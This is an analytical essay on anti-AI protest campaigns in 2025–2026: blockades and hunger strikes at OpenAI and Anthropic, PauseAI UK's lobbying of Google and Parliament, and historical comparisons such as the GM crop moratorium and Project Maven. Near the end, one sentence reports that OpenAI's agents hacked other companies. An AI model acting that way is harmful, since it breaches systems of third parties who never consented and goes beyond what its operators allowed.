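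One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher. Her lawyer subpoenaed Altman to support the necessity defence, but the court quashed the subpoena, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). The jury convicted her of four offences, including trespass and interfering with a business. Jurors did not accept that her fears justified breaking the law, ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reported. Khan's *AI Safety Protester Jailed* (2026) reported that the court sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven.

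The blockade did little to obstruct OpenAI, since the police cleared the door and the company trains its models elsewhere. It was more effective as publicity, but only after a long delay. When the trial began, about 20 Stop AI members held a press conference, and Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that came in response to the group's press release. After Kaufmyn went to jail on 14 August 2026, she made headlines abroad as the first person believed to have been jailed for an anti-AI protest. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported that she had wanted to "sound the alarm".

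Holdo (2026), in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, defended her and quoted the physicist Max Tegmark, who contrasted her sentence with the freedom of chief executives who say their own products might cause human extinction. The district attorney, however, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters could endanger public safety "as a means to an end". The publicity came from the punishment, and newspapers will lose interest in similar actions if jail sentences become routine.

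### Arrests and hunger strikes at Anthropic

Anthropic's headquarters became the main site for such protests in November 2026. More than 100 people rallied there on 19 November, the day the company's shares began trading, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Some wanted AI companies to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors. Police arrested about four people. Those arrested had blocked the front doors and included Stop AI's co-founder Guido Reichstadter, according to Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026).

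Four days later, Elliot Callender began his hunger strike there. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Anthropic had recently told investors its technology had passed a threshold requiring precautions against recursive self-improvement. Callender wanted the company to stop working on self-improving AI. He published eight conditions and said that meeting any one of them would end his strike, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026).

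Anthropic could meet one of the conditions by putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or another by halting AI development and spending at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Governments could meet one of two others by ratifying a treaty halting AI development, or by using executive powers in California or Washington to stop recursive self-improvement. The remaining four covered his health, a collapse of civil infrastructure, a theoretical breakthrough and finding a better use for his time.

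The warning label is by far the easiest demand for Anthropic to grant, and TechSpot noted that the company had already given investors a similar warning. The label would not affect development. Callender said that if Anthropic agreed, he would take the same demand to OpenAI. Davis received no immediate reply from the company.

Earlier hunger strikes are not encouraging. In September 2025 Reichstadter began a fast outside Anthropic, asking Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to development. He stopped after 30 days because his body was starting to shut down, and Amodei had not responded. Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind in London at the same time. Trazzi fainted and then stopped on the advice of two doctors, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025).

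Reichstadter's supporters thought Anthropic was a good choice because many of its employees cared about safety and would argue about his hunger strike among themselves. Sceptics answered that one man's fast couldn't coerce the company and would mainly reach people who already agreed with him. Amodei's silence fits the sceptics' view, but it doesn't show what employees discussed.

### Employees and the fear of violence

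Employees are among the most useful people protesters can meet outside a headquarters, but they are easy to antagonise. More than a thousand signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, joined the November rally outside its office. Elmore's strategy of making the job less respectable might produce more resignations like Coxon's, but it could also silence sympathetic staff who intend to stay. Trazzi's invitation to march seems better for a group that needs those employees to press their chief executive for a promise. Organisers can't easily do both, because employees who feel accused are unlikely to join the protest.

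Threats and attacks on OpenAI have made this harder. In November 2025 police warned that Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's other co-founder, could be armed and dangerous. Techdirt reported that callers had told police he was threatening to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. He disappeared, and Stop AI's members had still not seen him when Kaufmyn's trial began.

In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break the glass doors with a chair, according to Fortune (2026). He had been active on PauseAI's Discord server, an online chat forum. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

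PauseAI forbids lawbreaking at its protests, and Stop AI's founders split from it over this rule. Elmore also ruled out legal disruption because she wanted the group to be "unimpeachable". She thought stunts could still help if another organisation performed them, and gave the animal rights group PETA as an example. People would tell her that her vegetarianism was fine as long as she wasn't like PETA, but she believed their views on animals shifted anyway.

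That division of labour works only if the public can tell the groups apart. After the attack on Altman's home, Fortune introduced PauseAI and Stop AI together, as two anti-AI groups with similar names.

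## Judging which target gets results

A protest against either a company or a government can produce press coverage, recruits, a meeting, a commitment or a rule. Only a government can pass a law, but ministers can break promises as easily as companies can.

The most valuable results, changes in company or government policy, are also the hardest to trace to a protest. News coverage of a march clearly results from the march, and organisers can ask new volunteers how they heard about the group. But a chief executive or minister who changes policy usually has several reasons, and may not admit that protesters were one of them.

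Timing alone is weak evidence that a protest caused a decision. OpenAI paused its model training soon after the march on its office in July 2026, but Sam Altman attributed the pause to the security breach. Campaigners who claim a success need better evidence, such as a statement from someone who made the decision or a document that contains the campaigners' wording. A comparison with a similar company or politician that nobody pressured would also help.

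### The letter to Demis Hassabis

PauseAI UK has targeted both governments and AI companies, and Joseph Miller has published enough detail for outsiders to check some of the group's results. Its main company campaign concerned the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other developers signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to say whether governments or other outsiders had taken part in testing.

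Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. TIME reported that a short document with a brief section on safety followed 22 days later. A fuller report came out on 28 April, but it did not name the outside testers it mentioned. Google's head of product for Gemini had explained the delay by calling the release "experimental", although hundreds of millions of people could already use the model.

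PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind in June, and PauseAI UK published its open *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) on 29 August. The letter asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say who tested each model and when. Volunteers emailed their MPs to ask for signatures, and 63 politicians signed, only 14 of them MPs. Another 22 sat in the House of Lords and 27 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Miller told TIME that other companies worried him too, but that the group had chosen Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London.

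Google did not accept the complaint, and a spokesperson insisted that the company was fulfilling its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). But Google gave TIME some of the information that the letter asked for. It named three outside testers and said that the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. Google had not answered an earlier media question about government testing. This small disclosure is the result most plausibly due to the letter, although TIME's reporter also deserves some credit.

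Gemini 3 Pro came out in November, less than three months after the letter. This time Google gave the institute early access, according to its *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. Google also published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) that month. Both steps moved Google towards what the politicians wanted.

It is much less clear whether Google moved because of them. Its announcement doesn't mention the letter, and there is another plausible explanation. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), Google DeepMind said it had worked with the institute on testing since November 2023 and was expanding the partnership to include wider research. That partnership announcement came in December, so the two sides may well have been discussing closer cooperation when Gemini 3 Pro was nearly ready. It doesn't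 specify whether the institute had tested models older than Gemini 2.5 Pro before their release. If it had, Gemini 2.5 Pro was a lapse that Google might have corrected anyway.

A comparison with other developers would help. If the institute also began getting earlier access to models from companies the letter didn't mention, the letter would be a less likely explanation for Google's change. A written parliamentary question in January 2026 asked about access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

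Even if the letter did make the difference, the gain is fragile. The institute tests models under voluntary agreements, as Fortune (2025) reported, so Google could withhold its next model. Miller himself concluded that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and that Britain needed regulation.

### PauseAI UK in Parliament

In October 2025 PauseAI UK held a screening in Parliament of Michaël Trazzi's documentary about SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill. Two MPs, one Lord and four or five parliamentary staff came. The group had a bigger success in December, when MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber. Miller says PauseAI UK proposed the debate, helped organise it, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches.

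The official record supports much of this. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, thanked Miller and his colleague Jonathan Bostock for helping him prepare, and urged MPs to read PauseAI's briefing, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament (2025). Miller believes that Mohamed, Ben Lake and Shockat Adam used the group's notes in their speeches. Adam told MPs that intense lobbying had killed the Californian bill, which is consistent with that, though he could have learned it elsewhere.

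PauseAI UK therefore has much stronger evidence that it influenced the debate than that it influenced Google. The debate itself achieved less. MPs cannot vote on the topic of a Westminster Hall debate, and many spent their three minutes on chatbots, scams or schools. Several called for an AI bill, but Narayan answered that he couldn't predict what future sessions of Parliament would contain, and that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025) reproduces his speech).

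The group also wanted to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that the AI Security Institute would be told about cyberattacks that used AI in new ways. Miller says Mohamed tabled one of its proposals. In February 2026 a committee considered a set of Mohamed's amendments, one of which would have required officials to share technical details of certain AI-related incidents with the institute within 72 hours. This closely matches PauseAI UK's idea, although TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) doesn't name the group. The Conservative spokesman who introduced the amendments had not discussed them with Mohamed. Narayan opposed them because he didn't want the bill to single out one source of risk, and the committee let the lead amendment drop without a vote.

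For comparison, ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, has concentrated on briefing politicians. Its staff ask them to sign a statement that recognises extinction risk and calls for binding regulation. Between December 2024 and May 2026, about three full-time advisers helped to collect 125 signatures from British parliamentarians, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Among politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support it, nearly half later signed. Its British supporters also sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures.

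These figures suggest that a good briefing gets a politician's signature with far fewer resources than mass emailing does. However, they come from an assessment by members of a community that works with ControlAI, and signing is easier for a politician than voting against the government. The same assessment describes the Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign that began in 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Public pressure seems to have mattered more in this campaign, which ended in a law, but Friends of the Earth had well over 100 staff and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem.

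Campaigners also have less access to ministers than to ordinary MPs. Sympathetic MPs can raise PauseAI UK's concerns in public, but lgonza's post shows that Google and DeepMind had 37 recorded meetings about AI with the technology department from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while all organisations from outside the industry had 28 in total.

As more groups lobby, it becomes harder to tell which deserves credit. In March 2026 MPs tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists 11 sponsors, four of whom had signed the letter to Hassabis. By September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting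 under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). Both groups might claim some credit for this. But by then the United States had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and OpenAI's agents had hacked other companies, and either event could have alarmed ministers without any help from campaigners.

### How Europe turned against GM crops

Older movements have had time to succeed or fail. In 2023 Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had joined several AI protests, studied the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops to see whether protests could bring about a US pause in AI development. He spent 70 to 80 hours reading about the campaign and surveyed six historians. He was less confident in his lessons about AI, for which he spent only about ten more hours on research into social movements.

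Activists had questioned GM technology since the 1980s, while most Europeans knew little about it. Opinion turned after 1996, when the first GM crops arrived during the crisis over mad cow disease. The cloning of Dolly the sheep made news the following February. The disease and the cloning both made people more suspicious of what scientists and farmers were doing, though neither had anything to do with GM food. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

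European governments acted against GM food before supermarkets did. In 1997 many of them banned GM products that the EU had approved. Friends of the Earth and other groups pressured supermarkets, and the British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998. Other big supermarkets and food manufacturers followed by the spring of 1999. In June 1999 five countries refused to approve any new GM products, starting an EU-wide moratorium that lasted until about 2002.

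This order counts against the idea that companies gave way first and politicians followed. Harrison concluded that the supermarket campaigns reinforced a trend that the national bans had started, and helped make the moratorium possible by showing politicians what consumers wanted. He gave more weight to the protesters' allies in government, including Green parties, and to each country's freedom to set its own rules. In 2023 he thought that AI protesters' main obstacle was a lack of such allies, and that this outweighed his reasons for optimism.

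The supermarkets are also a misleading model for a march on Anthropic, because they sold food rather than making GM seeds. Their customers could shop elsewhere, and they could replace one ingredient with another at modest cost. Monsanto, which made the seeds, kept its business in the United States, where farmers were growing more than 70 million hectares of GM crops by 2018. The AI equivalent of the supermarket campaign would target the businesses and public bodies that buy models. A bank would lose more by giving up AI than a supermarket would by changing its soya supplier, but it would lose very little by switching developers. Such a campaign could therefore punish the least careful developer more easily than it could stop all developers.

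Europe could also restrict GM crops without asking other countries to do the same, and few governments saw the crops as a source of military power. The protesters' success doesn't show that they were right. Harrison agreed with a critic that Europe had overregulated the crops, which most scientists consider safe.

### Whether customers and investors could stop AI

Harrison doubted that corporate campaigns could stop AI development, for three reasons. Developers were not working for short-term profit; OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022 and kept building. People used AI in so many ways that a boycott was impractical. And developers gave away many of their best models, so losing users cost them little.

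The argument about profit has weakened now that Anthropic is a listed company with a duty to tell shareholders about serious risks. Protesters can buy shares, question directors and quote the company's own warnings. However, people who buy shares in a fast-growing AI company usually want it to keep growing. They may press it to avoid a scandal or a lawsuit, but a long pause would threaten that growth.

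Boycotts have become less practical. By November 2025 the AI summaries in Google's search engine had two billion users a month, according to Google's announcement of Gemini 3. Many of those people had never chosen to use AI and would have to change search engine to avoid it. The argument about free models still applies to these users, but it is weaker for developers that earn most of their money from businesses. Such a company would be hurt more if a few large customers cancelled their contracts than if thousands of people deleted a free app.

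Harrison thought pressure could still win smaller changes from companies than a pause, and his best example is Project Maven, in which Google was helping the US Department of Defense use AI to identify people and objects in drone footage. After the work became public in March 2018, about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

There is a strong case that the protest caused Google to give up Maven, because the employees made a specific demand, Google met it within months, and the company depended on people it would struggle to replace. But Maven was one contract that Google could give up without changing its main business. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped the promise it had made after the protest not to develop AI for weapons. Employees can probably win a demand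 about a particular customer or safety test. But a pause would require the company to stop the work it hired them to do, and rivals could take over that work as they did Maven.

Harrison also advised protesters to blame AI companies more openly. He argued that abstract arguments about risk rarely move people to act, whereas most successful movements accuse someone of an injustice. This advice is compatible with his doubts about corporate campaigns, because protesters can blame a company while demanding that the government act. Holly Elmore chose her protests in roughly this way.

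### Protests, share prices and votes

Brayden King and Sarah Soule tested whether protests hurt companies in *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007). They studied protests against American corporations between 1962 and 1990 and compared each company's share price with what the wider market would have predicted. The difference is the abnormal return:

*abnormal return = actual return − expected return*

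If a share would normally have risen by 1% along with the market but fell by 0.5%, its abnormal return is −1.5%. Protests were associated with an average fall of about 0.4% to 1%. The fall was larger when a protest concerned workers or consumers and when it got more coverage. It was smaller when the press had already written a lot about the company, probably because investors had other information.

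That is discouraging for protests about extinction, because journalists write about AI companies constantly and extinction is not a labour dispute or a consumer complaint in the usual sense. A protest about jobs or harm to children might worry investors more. For a company worth $1 trillion, a fall of 0.4% to 1% would cost shareholders $4 billion to $10 billion, but technology shares often move that much on an ordinary day. Researchers also could not use this method on the rally outside Anthropic on 19 November, because its shares had no trading history for calculating an expected return.

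A study of votes gives better evidence of causation. Andreas Madestam and colleagues, in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Big rallies tend to happen where a cause is already popular, so simply comparing large and small ones would be misleading. The researchers instead compared rainy and dry rallies in places that had been equally likely to get rain that day, counting a rally as rainy if at least 0.1 inches fell. Rain kept people at home, but there was no other obvious way it could affect an election 18 months later.

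More people attended rallies where the weather stayed dry, and in those places the local movement grew stronger and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 midterm elections. Each additional protester led to well over one additional Republican vote. Members of Congress from places with larger rallies also voted more conservatively. The rallies revealed opinions people already held, and they also changed minds and built local groups.

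This supports the argument for building a constituency, but in many districts at once. A thousand people in London or San Francisco may impress journalists, but the Tea Party's influence came from rallies in hundreds of places, each with its own representative. The walkout across 50 US cities and campuses in October 2026 was closer to that pattern than any march on a company's headquarters. But AI protesters have no equivalent of the Republican Party, which shared many of the Tea Party's aims and could turn its supporters into votes. And with about two dozen people at a site, as in San Francisco, rain would change turnout too little for anyone to measure the effect.

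Kevin Young, Tarun Banerjee and Michael Schwartz, by contrast, argue in *Levers of Power* (2020) that movements should target businesses rather than politicians. In their view, politicians depend on corporations, which decide where to invest and whom to employ. A movement that lobbies politicians is therefore competing with people who can damage the economy by withholding investment. They think it does better to disrupt business directly until executives decide that reform would cost them less than continued conflict. Politicians can then act without fear of those executives. In one of their examples, civil rights protesters in Birmingham, Alabama, boycotted and disrupted the city's shops in 1963 until business leaders agreed to desegregate.

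The book draws on selected historical cases, so it can show how such pressure works but not how often it succeeds. The pressure it describes also depends on imposing substantial costs, which AI protests haven't done. Black customers in Birmingham withheld money that shopkeepers needed, while a few hundred people walking past OpenAI's office cost it almost nothing, and the 2025 blockade of its door cost it little more. Employees who refuse to work, large customers who leave and towns that reject data centres could impose real costs. If the argument is right, campaigners who want to pressure AI companies should spend less time at headquarters and more time with those people.

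None of these studies compares the same demand at both kinds of target, and they measure different outcomes. King and Soule measured share prices, Madestam and colleagues measured votes, and Young and colleagues measured concessions. It will also be easier to learn what works on politicians than on companies. Britain has 650 MPs, so a group could choose at random which of them its volunteers contact first and see whether those MPs are more likely to sign a statement. A similar experiment on chief executives couldn't teach us much, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and they all watch one another.
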